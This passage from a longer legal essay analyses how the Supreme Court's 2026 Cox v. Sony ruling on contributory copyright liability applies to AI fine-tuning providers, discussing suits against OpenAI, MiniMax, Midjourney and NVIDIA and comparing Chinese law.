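A fine-tuning provider would face a serious risk of liability if it advertised to people searching for pirated novels, or if its staff discussed how to win over the customers of a service that a court had just closed for copying books. An offer to train a model on a company's own reports would not show that the provider encouraged infringement. Offers to imitate a famous novelist are less clear, because copyright protects an author's text but not her style. Sony had urged customers to "build a library" of recordings, and Souter did not count this as encouragement to infringe because some libraries were lawful. A provider could make the same argument about imitating style, unless its advertisements showed the fine-tuned model reproducing the novelist's text.

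Many services also display examples of what customers can make. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted songs to show people how to share files, and Posner treated it as an invitation to infringe. A gallery that the provider filled with variants for reproducing living authors' books would be similar. The provider would have a better defence if customers uploaded the examples, but it would lose much of that advantage by choosing which ones to promote or by creating a category for current bestsellers.

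Default filters are harder to interpret. OpenAI's safety tests leave out copyright infringement. A copyright owner could compare this with LimeWire's selective filtering, but the comparison is weak because a copyright check, unlike a check for dangerous instructions, requires knowing who owns the training data. Souter's footnote would also protect a provider that never built a copyright check, if there were no other evidence against it.

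A provider that built a copyright filter and then left it off would have to explain why. It would have a good answer if its tests had shown that the filter mostly stopped novelists from training on their own books. But if its emails showed that it feared losing customers to a less careful competitor, it would be in much the same position as Lime Wire.

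## Cox v. Sony Music and the suits against AI generators

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox Communications, an American internet provider, even though the company's employees had shown concern for revenue when they discussed copyright complaints. A similar concern, the fear of losing users to a rival program, had counted against Lime Wire in 2011. The Cox decision also ruled out the argument that most copyright owners had been making in suits against AI companies over what users generate.

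### What Cox knew about its subscribers

Sony Music and other record companies used the firm MarkMonitor to find people sharing songs unlawfully. MarkMonitor's software could trace an upload or download to an IP address, the number that identifies a subscriber's internet connection. The firm sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

Cox had about 6 million subscribers. It said it warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after further ones, and considered closing the account after 13. The record companies pointed out that Cox had closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. Both sides' figures may be accurate, since a subscriber who stops after one warning never reaches 13 notices,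 but Cox was clearly lenient with those who didn't stop.

A jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, overturned the finding of vicarious liability and ordered a new assessment of damages. It upheld the finding of contributory liability under the material contribution rule, which makes a company liable if it knows about someone's infringement and materially helps with it. Ochoa points out that appeals courts had used this rule for more than 50 years. Cox had a weak case under it because it kept serving accounts it expected to infringe again.

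### Why knowledge is not intent

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, rejected the material contribution rule. That left inducement and tailoring as the only ways to prove the intent that contributory liability requires. Thomas was "loath to expand" liability beyond the forms the Court had already recognised, and added that the patent statute contains a provision corresponding to each.

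The case was easy under these tests. The record companies had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement, and Cox had discouraged it with warnings and suspensions. People also use internet access for many things besides piracy. Even the Fourth Circuit had neither suggested that Cox induced infringement nor denied that its service had substantial lawful uses.

Thomas presented all this as a plain reading of earlier cases, which is hard to accept. He took the two tests from Justice Ginsburg's opinion in Grokster. Ochoa notes that she wrote for only three justices, never used the word "tailored", and did not suggest that these were the only routes to liability. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse the majority of mischaracterising precedent and distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent". The complaint about intent seems fair. The law often treats people as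 intending a result if they act knowing it is practically certain, and Cox had good reason to expect more infringement from an account with a dozen notices. But lower courts must follow the rule even if the justices explained it badly.

It is less clear how the rule applies to fine-tuning. Thomas summarised the rule as protecting a company that merely provides "a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will infringe. A novelist could argue that the provider doesn't offer variants to the general public, because it makes each one for a single customer. The provider would reply that it sells a fine-tuning service, which anyone can buy.

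It is also unclear whose intent a tailored variant reveals. If a product is good only for infringement, a court can usually infer the seller's intent, because the seller designed it and must have known what it was for. But a fine-tuning provider's machines build the variant automatically from data the customer chose, so the customer did most of the tailoring.

The patent provision that Thomas compared to the tailoring test applies to a seller who knows that its product is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. Thomas didn't say whether a copyright owner must also prove this knowledge. If that proof is required, a provider that never looked at the dataset could have a good defence even if a court judged the variant alone. A provider that kept running the variant after a well-documented complaint would be in a much worse position. So although knowledge alone is not enough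 for liability under Cox, it could still decide a case in which the variant has no substantial lawful use.

### Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's limit on liability. She thought courts should also be able to hold a company liable for aiding and abetting, because the Court had written in Grokster that Sony was never meant to rule out "fault-based liability derived from the common law".

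Aiding and abetting liability requires the defendant to help with a wrongful act and intend it to succeed, so carelessness is not enough. Sotomayor accepted that a court can sometimes infer this intent from what the defendant knew. Someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot.

She relied on two recent Supreme Court decisions to show how specific the knowledge must be. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that social media companies had helped ISIS by hosting its posts. They lost partly because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico couldn't plausibly allege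 that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

Sotomayor thought that Cox had a similar gap in its knowledge. A notice identified the connection used to infringe but not the person who used it. In a family home, that could be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of customers themselves. Cox was at most indifferent to what these people did, which does not show that it intended to help them infringe.

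A company that hosts fine-tuned variants has a much smaller gap in its knowledge. It may not know which employee of a business customer is responsible, but it can trace a variant to the account and dataset that produced it. Under Sotomayor's test, which only two justices supported, a novelist would have a reasonable case if she sent the provider good evidence about one variant and got no response. The provider would probably not be liable if it had processed the same job automatically and never heard from her.

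### What is left of the safe harbour

Sotomayor also objected that the majority had made the 1998 safe harbour pointless for internet providers. Its protection gives them a reason to close repeat infringers' accounts only if they might otherwise be liable. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection to a customer who openly says that a more scrupulous company cut him off for years of piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing if the Court adopted that rule.

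Thomas answered that the safe harbour law creates defences and doesn't make anyone liable. It also provides that failing to meet its conditions must not count against a company's other defences. He is right about the text, but he didn't explain why Congress would have protected internet providers from a liability they did not face.

Her objection is weaker for companies that store customers' material. Ochoa argues that these hosts should keep following the notice procedure because they can still be directly or vicariously liable, and neither form of liability requires intent. Some companies may disagree. After Cox, Google dropped a safe harbour defence in a suit over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026).

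The Fourth Circuit's reasons for clearing Cox of vicarious liability may also be less helpful to a fine-tuning provider. Cox's subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so the company would have earned the same if all of them had stopped infringing. The record companies showed that file-sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic, and that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid higher fees for using more data. The judges thought this proved little, because people also use a lot of data for lawful films and video games.

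Fine-tuning providers usually charge by the amount of training. If a customer gave up a plan to copy a novelist's books, the provider would lose the fee for that job, even if it was only 66 cents. This ties income to infringement more closely than the record companies could show against Cox. The provider could still argue that it charges the same for lawful data. Ochoa reports that most courts treat the power to cut off a customer as sufficient control.

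### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times Company sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In one contributory infringement claim, it accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI copy articles to train its models. In another, it argued that if users infringe copyright when a chatbot gives them copied text, OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to that infringement.

Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, allowed the contributory claims to proceed in April 2025. He distinguished the Betamax case on the ground that OpenAI, unlike Sony, has an ongoing relationship with its users.

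The distinction stopped helping the Times after Cox. OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the parties' written allegations, without a trial. The Times gave up its claim about users in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, filed on June 25, 2026. In August, Stein dismissed with prejudice that claim and a similar one by a group of regional newspapers, so the newspapers cannot bring them again.

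His order is not much of a precedent on what general AI models are capable of, because the newspapers had already agreed to the dismissal. He didn't have to decide whether OpenAI encouraged infringement or whether its models have enough lawful uses. The models obviously have many lawful uses, which is presumably why the Times did not argue that OpenAI had tailored them to infringement. Another publisher, Ziff Davis, also dropped its contributory claim. However, Stein had put the part about newer models, including GPT-5, on hold, and he dismissed that part without prejudice, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* records. Ziff Davis could therefore try again over those models if it found evidence of encouragement.

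Even before Cox, it was hard to base a claim on what users might do. Music publishers sued Anthropic because its model could produce copyrighted lyrics. A judge dismissed their contributory and vicarious claims, but allowed them to amend, because they had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for the lyrics, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The publishers later dropped these claims, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* noted after Cox. A novelist suing a fine-tuning provider might identify the users more easily, because the provider's records would show which customer trained on her books, and possibly what the customer then asked the variant to produce.

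### Customising a product and tailoring it to infringement

The Times also tried to save its claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI with training. It asked for permission to argue that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and had supplied tools tailored to that infringement. In its proposed new complaint, it said that Microsoft built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and curated it to feature the newspaper's work disproportionately.

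On August 6, 2026, Stein refused to let the newspapers add the new allegations. He reasoned that copyright owners could have argued inducement or tailoring before Cox, that the newspapers had chosen not to, and that allowing the change would mean reopening discovery on Microsoft's intent. His decision was about timing, and he did not rule on whether the new allegations were sufficient. The decision is still a practical problem for copyright owners who sued before Cox and built their cases around what the defendant knew.

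A group of authors in the same litigation argued that their complaint already covered tailoring, because it described the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI as "bespoke" and "tailored". In a September 2026 brief asking Stein to dismiss the claim, Microsoft (2026) replied that customising a product for a customer or a task is not the same as tailoring it to infringement. The authors had said that OpenAI could have trained its models on licensed or public-domain books. OpenAI would have used the same supercomputer for that.

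This argument is persuasive, and a fine-tuning provider could use most of it. The provider's machines can train on any dataset, and making something to order for a customer does not show that the provider intends the customer to infringe. The argument is less useful for defending a finished variant. The supercomputer was the same machine whether OpenAI gave it pirated or licensed books, but a variant's weights depend on its training data, so a variant trained on one novelist's books is hard to compare to a machine that could still be used with lawful material.

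Microsoft's argument also doesn't help a company that supplies a part whose only use is unlawful. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) explains that authors suing NVIDIA survived a motion to dismiss in May 2026 by attacking particular scripts within a larger toolkit.

### MiniMax's advertisements

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had stronger evidence of encouragement when they sued MiniMax over Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from written prompts. MiniMax, the trade name of a Shanghai developer and its Singapore affiliate, marketed Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

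Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the studios accused MiniMax of advertising on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated pictures and videos of their characters, and of paying Instagram users to promote the service with more of them. The studios also alleged that Hailuo AI often added costumes, backgrounds and other details of a character that the prompt had not mentioned. They said MiniMax kept offering the service after they sent a letter documenting the infringement and asking it to stop.

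In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. He held that the studios had plausibly alleged direct and contributory infringement, and that MiniMax had taken affirmative steps to induce infringement through its targeted advertising. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026) notes that his opinion included one of the studios' examples, showing the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO.

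This fits Cox well, because the studios could point to material that MiniMax itself had published. The slogan would have been much weaker evidence without the pictures, because a studio in someone's pocket could make original films, just as Sony's customers could lawfully build a library of recordings. But an advertisement with a generated Disney character shows people that the service can make Disney characters, and it is hard to see why MiniMax would have paid for one unless it expected this to attract customers.

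The ruling only means that the studios' allegations, if true, would support their claims. The studios would still have to prove inducement, including that actual users infringed. The sample outputs before the judge came from the studios' own lawyers. Similarly, in the Betamax case, the only owner of a recorder the studios sued was a client of their law firm.

### Midjourney and the meaning of encouragement

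Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have also sued Midjourney, another image generator, which is testing how far this reasoning goes. In July 2026 it asked for judgment on their contributory claim, arguing that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit its service to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reported that Midjourney also said there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to make it.

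The studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread Cox, which still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They are right about the law, and Midjourney doesn't seem to dispute that inducement claims survive. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anything Midjourney did counts as inducement.

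In its final brief, on August 25, Midjourney argued that the studios had combined conclusory allegations, unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties for which it was not responsible, and that none of this was the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement the Supreme Court requires (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). In Grokster, however, the Court inferred intent from several facts that would have been unconvincing alone. If the studios have evidence of Midjourney's own promotion, a judge could reasonably consider it alongside weaker facts, such as the absence of a filter. But several failures to prevent infringement shouldn't be enough, even together, because none of them is encouragement.

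Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). His decision would help fine-tuning companies judge how risky it is to promote themselves with customers' work, particularly if he finds that Midjourney's conduct was less explicit than MiniMax's.

Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the studios' direct infringement claims will continue. A court order of September 29 requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the data it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports a similar split in a suit against Meta by publishers of Eminem's songs. The judge dismissed all their claims based on other people's infringement, but allowed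 them to argue that Meta itself had copied songs into the music libraries of its social media services.

### Can a company induce infringement by design?

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists based their inducement claim mainly on the image generator Stable Diffusion itself rather than on advertisements. They argued that it was built from copyrighted pictures and that infringement was part of how it operated. In 2024 Judge William Orrick, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, let the inducement claim against Stability AI proceed on the theory that the company had created the model to facilitate infringement by design. The artists also sued Midjourney, but in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Midjourney, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* they defended claims that Midjourney had itself infringed their copyrights.

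Cox has since made the design theory harder to sustain. Thomas's examples of inducement involve marketing or selling a product for infringement. If the artists instead argued that Stability tailored the model to infringement, they would have to address its lawful uses, which include making a huge range of pictures that copy nobody's work.

The theory may survive, though. In explaining why Cox was not liable, Thomas wrote that it "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier". That wording is looser than his definition of tailoring, which depends only on whether the service has enough lawful uses. Sotomayor also read the majority as leaving internet providers open to liability if they design their service to facilitate infringement. Copyright owners will probably quote both statements, but neither is as clear as the definition.

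A design choice is more convincing evidence that a company wanted people to infringe when the choice makes no sense otherwise. Training a general model on copyrighted pictures is weak evidence, because the developer may simply want a model that draws well. It would be much stronger evidence if a fine-tuning service wrote its software to collect a living author's books from pirate websites.

### Twitter's ignored notices

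Six days after the Cox decision, a federal court in Los Angeles still treated ignored notices as important. Photographer Michael Grecco's company had sued Twitter, now called X, over images that appeared on the site, alleging that Twitter did nothing about more than 100 takedown notices. In *Michael Grecco Productions, Inc. v. Twitter, Inc.* (2026), the court distinguished the Cox decision in a footnote, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. All three of the company's copyright theories survived, according to Frankfurt Kurnit.

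This is hard to reconcile with Cox. Thomas mentioned the warnings Cox sent only as a further reason why it had not induced infringement, and he didn't suggest that a company induces infringement by failing to send them. He wrote that contributory liability cannot rest only on knowledge and "insufficient action to prevent it", and doing nothing is the most extreme case of insufficient action. Sotomayor read the decision the same way, since she complained that Cox was now free to abandon its policy of responding to infringement.

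Ochoa writes that, taken literally, Cox means that even knowledge of specific infringing files is not inducement unless the provider also takes affirmative steps to promote infringement. His reading is more faithful to the opinion than Frankfurt Kurnit's suggestion that the Grecco ruling at least shows that Cox does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. Courts treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge, as Posner did in Aimster, and knowledge alone is no longer enough for liability.

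The court could have given a better reason for treating Twitter differently from an internet provider, which is that Twitter stores the photographs, shows them to people and can take down a single image without affecting anything else its users do. These differences are important, but Thomas stated his rule for "the provider of a service", without limiting it to companies that lack such control. The differences are more relevant to direct or vicarious liability, so the Grecco suit may deserve to continue even if the court's treatment of contributory infringement is wrong.

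eBay won a contributory infringement case after Cox, and it had honoured the copyright owner's notices. Goldman, in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, observes that Cox made this an easy decision but that eBay would probably have won under the old law too. The owner was representing himself and wanted eBay to stop the material from reappearing, a demand that courts had routinely rejected. Goldman, a law professor, expects better-funded copyright owners to press courts either to infer intent from knowledge or to expand direct and vicarious liability. The Grecco footnote is already an example of inferring intent from knowledge.

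While trial courts disagree about this, a fine-tuning provider would be unwise to rely on Cox and ignore the complaints it receives. It can stop hosting one variant at little cost, and a record of ignored notices might persuade a judge to let an expensive case continue. But Grecco's company could see its photographs on a public website, whereas a novelist may not learn that a private variant exists until copies of her books go on sale.

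## Nazemian v. NVIDIA: judging a toolkit or one part of it

Most plaintiffs suing over chatbots and image generators challenged whole products, which have many lawful uses. The authors suing NVIDIA avoided that difficulty by challenging one small part of a large product. A federal judge in California agreed to consider that part by itself, so his ruling bears directly on the unit of analysis problem.

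### The Pile and the scripts that fetch it

NVIDIA trains language models and supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit that other companies use to build their own. Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued NVIDIA in March 2024, after it had said publicly that it trained models on The Pile, a large collection of text. NVIDIA's documentation describes The Pile as a blend of 22 smaller datasets. The plaintiffs say that one of these, Books3, contained more than 195,000 books taken from Bibliotik, a website for pirated books.

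The suit was originally about NVIDIA's own copying. The plaintiffs explained in their *Notice of Motion and Motion to Modify Scheduling Order* (2025) that they learned more about NVIDIA's customers from documents the company handed over in September 2025. Until then they had seen only a vague statement on NVIDIA's website that it "provides utilities to download and prepare the Pile dataset". Judge Jon Tigar let them add contributory and vicarious infringement claims in January 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bad news for NVIDIA* (2026).

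The utilities are scripts, which are short programs that automate a task. NVIDIA's *Data Preparation*, a guide for users of the toolkit, describes one for the Pile, which comes in 30 compressed files and takes up more than 700 gigabytes. The script downloads the files, unpacks them, converts the text into a form that a model can train on, and deletes the files it no longer needs. NVIDIA estimates that each file takes about an hour, so one machine would need about 30 hours, but a customer can spread the work over 30 machines and finish in about one. The complaint quotes NVIDIA as saying that its code could download and extract all 30 files in about 70 minutes.

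### NVIDIA's argument and the authors' reply

In a brief filed nine days after the Cox decision, NVIDIA (2026) compared its toolkit to Cox's internet service. Customers can use the toolkit to prepare licensed or public-domain text, fine-tune models, recognise speech and analyse biological molecules. NVIDIA said that downloading The Pile was an optional setting, and that the plaintiffs had not identified any customer who used it. It argued that if a few possible misuses could make such a product unlawful, the makers of cloud platforms, compilers (programs that translate code for a computer to run) and data tools would also be at risk. It had earlier compared the toolkit to Microsoft Word, which people can use to edit documents whether or not they are under copyright.

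The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that they were suing over the scripts, not the whole toolkit. They said that a customer could not run the scripts without copying their books. They argued that the comparison with Word would work only if Word had a function that downloaded pirated books straight into a document, and that Cox would have been a different case if the company had given its subscribers software that automatically downloaded pirated films.

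### What Judge Tigar decided

On May 5, 2026, Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. According to TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026), he distinguished the scripts from Sony's recorders and Cox's internet service because the plaintiffs alleged that the scripts had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement". If that is true, the lawful uses of the rest of the toolkit don't matter under the tailoring test.

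Tigar also held that the authors had adequately alleged knowledge. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* explains that NVIDIA had trained its own models on The Pile before giving customers the means to download it, so the authors had alleged more than a general awareness of what the toolkit could do. Knowledge alone is not enough for liability after Cox, but Tigar still required the authors to show it. That requirement would help a fine-tuning provider that never looked at its customer's dataset.

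On inducement, NVIDIA argued that the authors needed to allege that it had advertised or promoted infringing uses. Tigar disagreed, holding that advertising is only one way to induce infringement and that developing and distributing the code could be another. He was right that advertising isn't essential, since the Court in Grokster also mentioned teaching people how to infringe. But treating the supply of a tool as encouragement is a bigger step, because the same scripts then satisfy both Cox tests. If NVIDIA later proves that the scripts have substantial lawful uses, it will defeat the tailoring theory, but the authors could still argue inducement, which doesn't depend on whether such uses exist.

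A month later, the Supreme Court unanimously held in the patent case *Hikma v. Amarin* that inducement requires "affirmative statements or actions" rather than omissions, according to Lerner David's *Supreme Court Clarifies Induced Infringement Standard and Reinforces Skinny-Label Protection*. Distributing a script is an action, so Tigar's reasoning would probably survive if courts applied the same rule to copyright.

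NVIDIA did persuade Tigar to dismiss the vicarious claim. The plaintiffs had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using pirated books. Nor had they shown that access to The Pile attracted customers to the toolkit. Tigar gave them 21 days to try again.

A company that hosts fine-tuned variants has more control than that, so the ruling helps it mainly on the question of financial benefit. Evidence that some customers copied books might not prove that the chance to copy books drew them to the service.

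### What the authors must still prove

Tigar had to assume that the authors' factual allegations were true. He did not find that NVIDIA wrote the scripts to help people infringe, or that any customer downloaded the authors' books. He also declined to rely on information about The Pile from a public website, so the court can consider that kind of evidence only at a later stage.

NVIDIA's own guide would help both sides. The company said in its brief that a customer had to modify the relevant part of the toolkit before it would download anything. In the guide, however, the default data preparation setting downloads The Pile. The guide also explains how to run this step without training a model, which supports the authors' description of the scripts as standalone tools.

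On the other hand, the script gets its data from a web address that the customer can change. The address in the guide leads to a copy of The Pile labelled "uncopyrighted". If that label is accurate, anyone who followed the guide would have received a version without the pirated books, and it would be hard to argue that the script had no lawful use. But the guide is for version 24.07, which NVIDIA probably released in July 2024, judging by the number. That is four months after the authors sued, so the guide may not show what earlier customers downloaded.

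NVIDIA also argues that training on books is fair use. If a court agreed, and held that fair use covered customers who download The Pile for training, the scripts would have a lawful use even when the download includes the pirated books.

The authors have since widened the case. Tigar let them file a second amended complaint on November 23, 2026, and they filed it the next day (Faisal, *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent*, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026), they allege that NVIDIA's file-sharing software uploaded parts of pirated books to strangers, and that NVIDIA shared such books with Adobe and two AI companies, Cohere and Imbue. These claims are mostly about what NVIDIA itself distributed.

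Tigar's permission to add them gives no new information about the scripts. He has scheduled a hearing for August 26, 2027, on whether the authors can represent a larger class, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. When he set that date, he left the timetable for summary judgment until later, so it may be some time before his view of the scripts is tested against evidence.

### Disc drives and Microsoft Word

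Patent courts had already considered whether to judge a whole product or one component. Their answers are relevant because the 1984 defence came from patent law.

In *Ricoh Company v. Quanta Computer* (Federal Circuit, 2008), Ricoh owned patents on methods of recording data on optical discs, and Quanta sold disc drives that could both read and write. Reading a disc did not infringe the patents, and the trial judge thought this lawful use was enough to protect Quanta. But the treatise chapter *Contributory Infringement Under §271(c)* explains that there was evidence the drives contained separate components used only for writing in the allegedly infringing way.

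The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the country, reversed that part of the decision. It held that a seller can be liable for a component useful only for infringement even if the larger product has substantial lawful uses. Otherwise, a seller could escape liability by putting the component inside a larger product with another, separable feature. Filewrapper's *Integrating infringing component into larger product does not escape contributory infringement* (2009) notes that the court relied on two copyright cases, Sony and Grokster. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, a law firm's guide, describes the decision as "severely limiting the most common defense to contributory infringement".

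Judge Gajarsa objected in dissent that the statute covers selling a component, whereas Quanta sold complete drives (quoted in IPBiz's *Ricoh wins (partial) remand over Quanta at CAFC*, 2008). He also thought the majority had let its policy concerns override the text. NVIDIA could make a similar argument from the wording of Cox, since Thomas referred to "the provided service" and NVIDIA provided a toolkit. The argument is weaker in copyright law, which has no statute on contributory liability for a court to contradict. Customers could also run the scripts without the rest of the toolkit, so it is reasonable to say that NVIDIA provided the scripts too.

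*i4i v. Microsoft* (2010) concerned Microsoft Word, the program NVIDIA chose as its example of an innocent tool. Word included an editor for custom XML, the labels that help software identify different parts of a document, and i4i owned a patent on a way of handling them. The Federal Circuit considered the uses of the editor, not the many uses of Word that have nothing to do with XML. Microsoft argued that the editor itself had lawful uses, because customers could save their documents in an older file format without infringing. The court upheld the verdict against Microsoft, reasoning that the jury could consider whether saving in the older format was practical for the editor's intended users. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2011 on other grounds.

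This reasoning would help a novelist answer the argument that a model fine-tuned on her books has a substantial non-infringing use because it can still draft emails. It gives some support to the view that a use the model can still serve may be too impractical to count as substantial.

The disc drive case is harder to apply because it depended on the components being separate. A LoRA add-on is a separate file, so a court could treat it like the writing components and ignore the base model's ability to draft emails. Full fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, so there is no separate part to examine. It would be strange if a provider's liability depended on the choice between these methods, since providers mainly use LoRA to save memory. Blackmun's approach in Sony would avoid that result, because a court would ask what the training added, whichever method the provider used.

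### The danger of slicing products too finely

Almost every product has some part that people use mostly for wrongdoing. A web browser, for example, has a button for saving pictures, and many of the pictures people save are under copyright. If a copyright owner can choose which part to sue over after seeing how people misuse the product, the defence may not protect anyone. Sony might have lost if the studios had sued only over the Betamax's tuner, since copyright owners had authorised few of the recordings people made with it.

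The usual reply is that a court should apply the "capable" test to the part as well. The browser's button can also save family photographs, and the Betamax could record Fred Rogers's programme with his permission. Neither would fail the test merely because most of its use was unlawful. A part would lose the defence only if it had no substantial lawful use.

This is a good reply to the browser example, but it doesn't settle how to describe the part. NVIDIA's code could be described as "a script that downloads a dataset from a chosen address", which has many lawful uses, or as "a script that downloads The Pile", which may have none. A copyright owner will prefer the narrower description. At the extreme, she could describe the browser's button as a tool for saving her own photographs, and no product could pass a test that allowed descriptions that narrow.

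Courts could limit this by considering a part alone only if the seller deliberately built it as a distinct function and could remove it without damaging the rest of the product. NVIDIA's scripts seem to meet both conditions, because the company wrote them for a particular dataset and could delete them while leaving customers free to train on anything else. An order against the scripts would also not give the authors control over the whole toolkit, the kind of result that worried the Court in 1984. The browser's button would still be safe because of its lawful uses.

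Even with this limit, judging parts separately would make lawsuits more expensive for developers. A company can often show without a trial that its whole product has lawful uses, but it may need months of evidence to show what one script was for. A copyright owner who can plausibly allege that a feature has no lawful use may therefore force the company to settle or remove the feature. This would hurt small developers most. But judging only the whole product would let any company protect a piracy tool by bundling it with popular software, which seems worse.

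### Scripts and fine-tuning services

An empty upload box is very different from NVIDIA's scripts because the customer finds the data and the provider supplies nothing unlawful. Even if a court considered the box separately from the rest of the service, it would have to take into account non-infringing uses such as uploading company reports, contracts and customers' own writing. Judging each feature separately would therefore do little harm to the defence of a provider that offers only an upload box.

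A preset recipe is riskier if it does more than choose technical settings. A one-click job that collected a living novelist's books from a pirate website would be very close to what the plaintiffs accuse NVIDIA of supplying, and the provider could not avoid the comparison by pointing to its other recipes. Supplying a dataset of pirated books would raise the same problem, especially if the provider had already used it to train its own models.

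A ready-made model of a film character also resembles the scripts more than the upload box does, because the provider has chosen what the customer can make. The model might still have lawful uses, such as work for the studio that owns the character. If the provider itself trained and distributed the model, the studio could also sue the provider for direct infringement.

But judging one customer's variant goes further than judging a feature. NVIDIA wrote its scripts in advance, knew which dataset they would fetch and offered them to customers generally. A provider that only lets customers upload their own data does none of this for a variant. A novelist could use Tigar's ruling to argue that other customers' lawful use of the service doesn't excuse a variant made to copy her books. She would still need to explain why the court should attribute the customer's choice of data to the provider.

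## Neutral technology in Chinese law before AI: the Kuro and QVOD cases

In China, a company can be liable for a customer's infringement even if it didn't intend the customer to infringe. Courts ask whether the company helped, and whether it knew or should have known what the customer was doing. They only partly accept the common defence that technology is neutral, meaning that the supplier of a tool with many uses shouldn't be liable for the infringing ones.

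### Joint liability for assisting a wrong

China has no separate category of contributory infringement. Chinese courts instead apply a general rule about wrongs that several people commit together, according to Xiao Ma's article comparing Chinese and American law. Article 1169 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, makes anyone who abets or aids an infringement jointly and severally liable with the infringer, according to China Justice Observer. The copyright owner can therefore collect all the damages from the helper.

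Scholars have disagreed about whether this rule suits online services, because a website and its users rarely have a common plan. Ma recounts that Ming Yang thought no common plan was needed. Wei Xu objected that joint wrongdoers must take part in the same lawsuit, and users often can't be found. This objection is weaker for a fine-tuning service, which has an account for every customer.

Four articles of the Code deal specifically with online services. Article 1194 makes users and providers liable for wrongs they commit online. Under Article 1195, the owner can notify the provider by sending preliminary evidence of infringement and proof of identity. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the user and take measures suited to the evidence and the type of service. If it doesn't, it is jointly liable for the additional harm. Under Article 1196, the user can reply with a declaration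 of non-infringement. The provider forwards this to the owner, and lifts the measures if the owner doesn't complain to the authorities or sue within a reasonable time.

A company can become liable in China for ignoring a valid takedown notice, whereas a company that ignores one in the United States loses a defence that it may not need after Cox.

Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes a provider jointly liable, even without a notice, if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights through its service and failed to take necessary measures. The previous statute, from 2010, used only the word "know", and Ma describes a fierce debate about whether that included "should have known". Some lawyers feared that many culpable companies would escape liability if rights owners had to prove actual knowledge, while others feared that the broader reading would impose a considerable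 duty of care on websites.

### What a provider should have known

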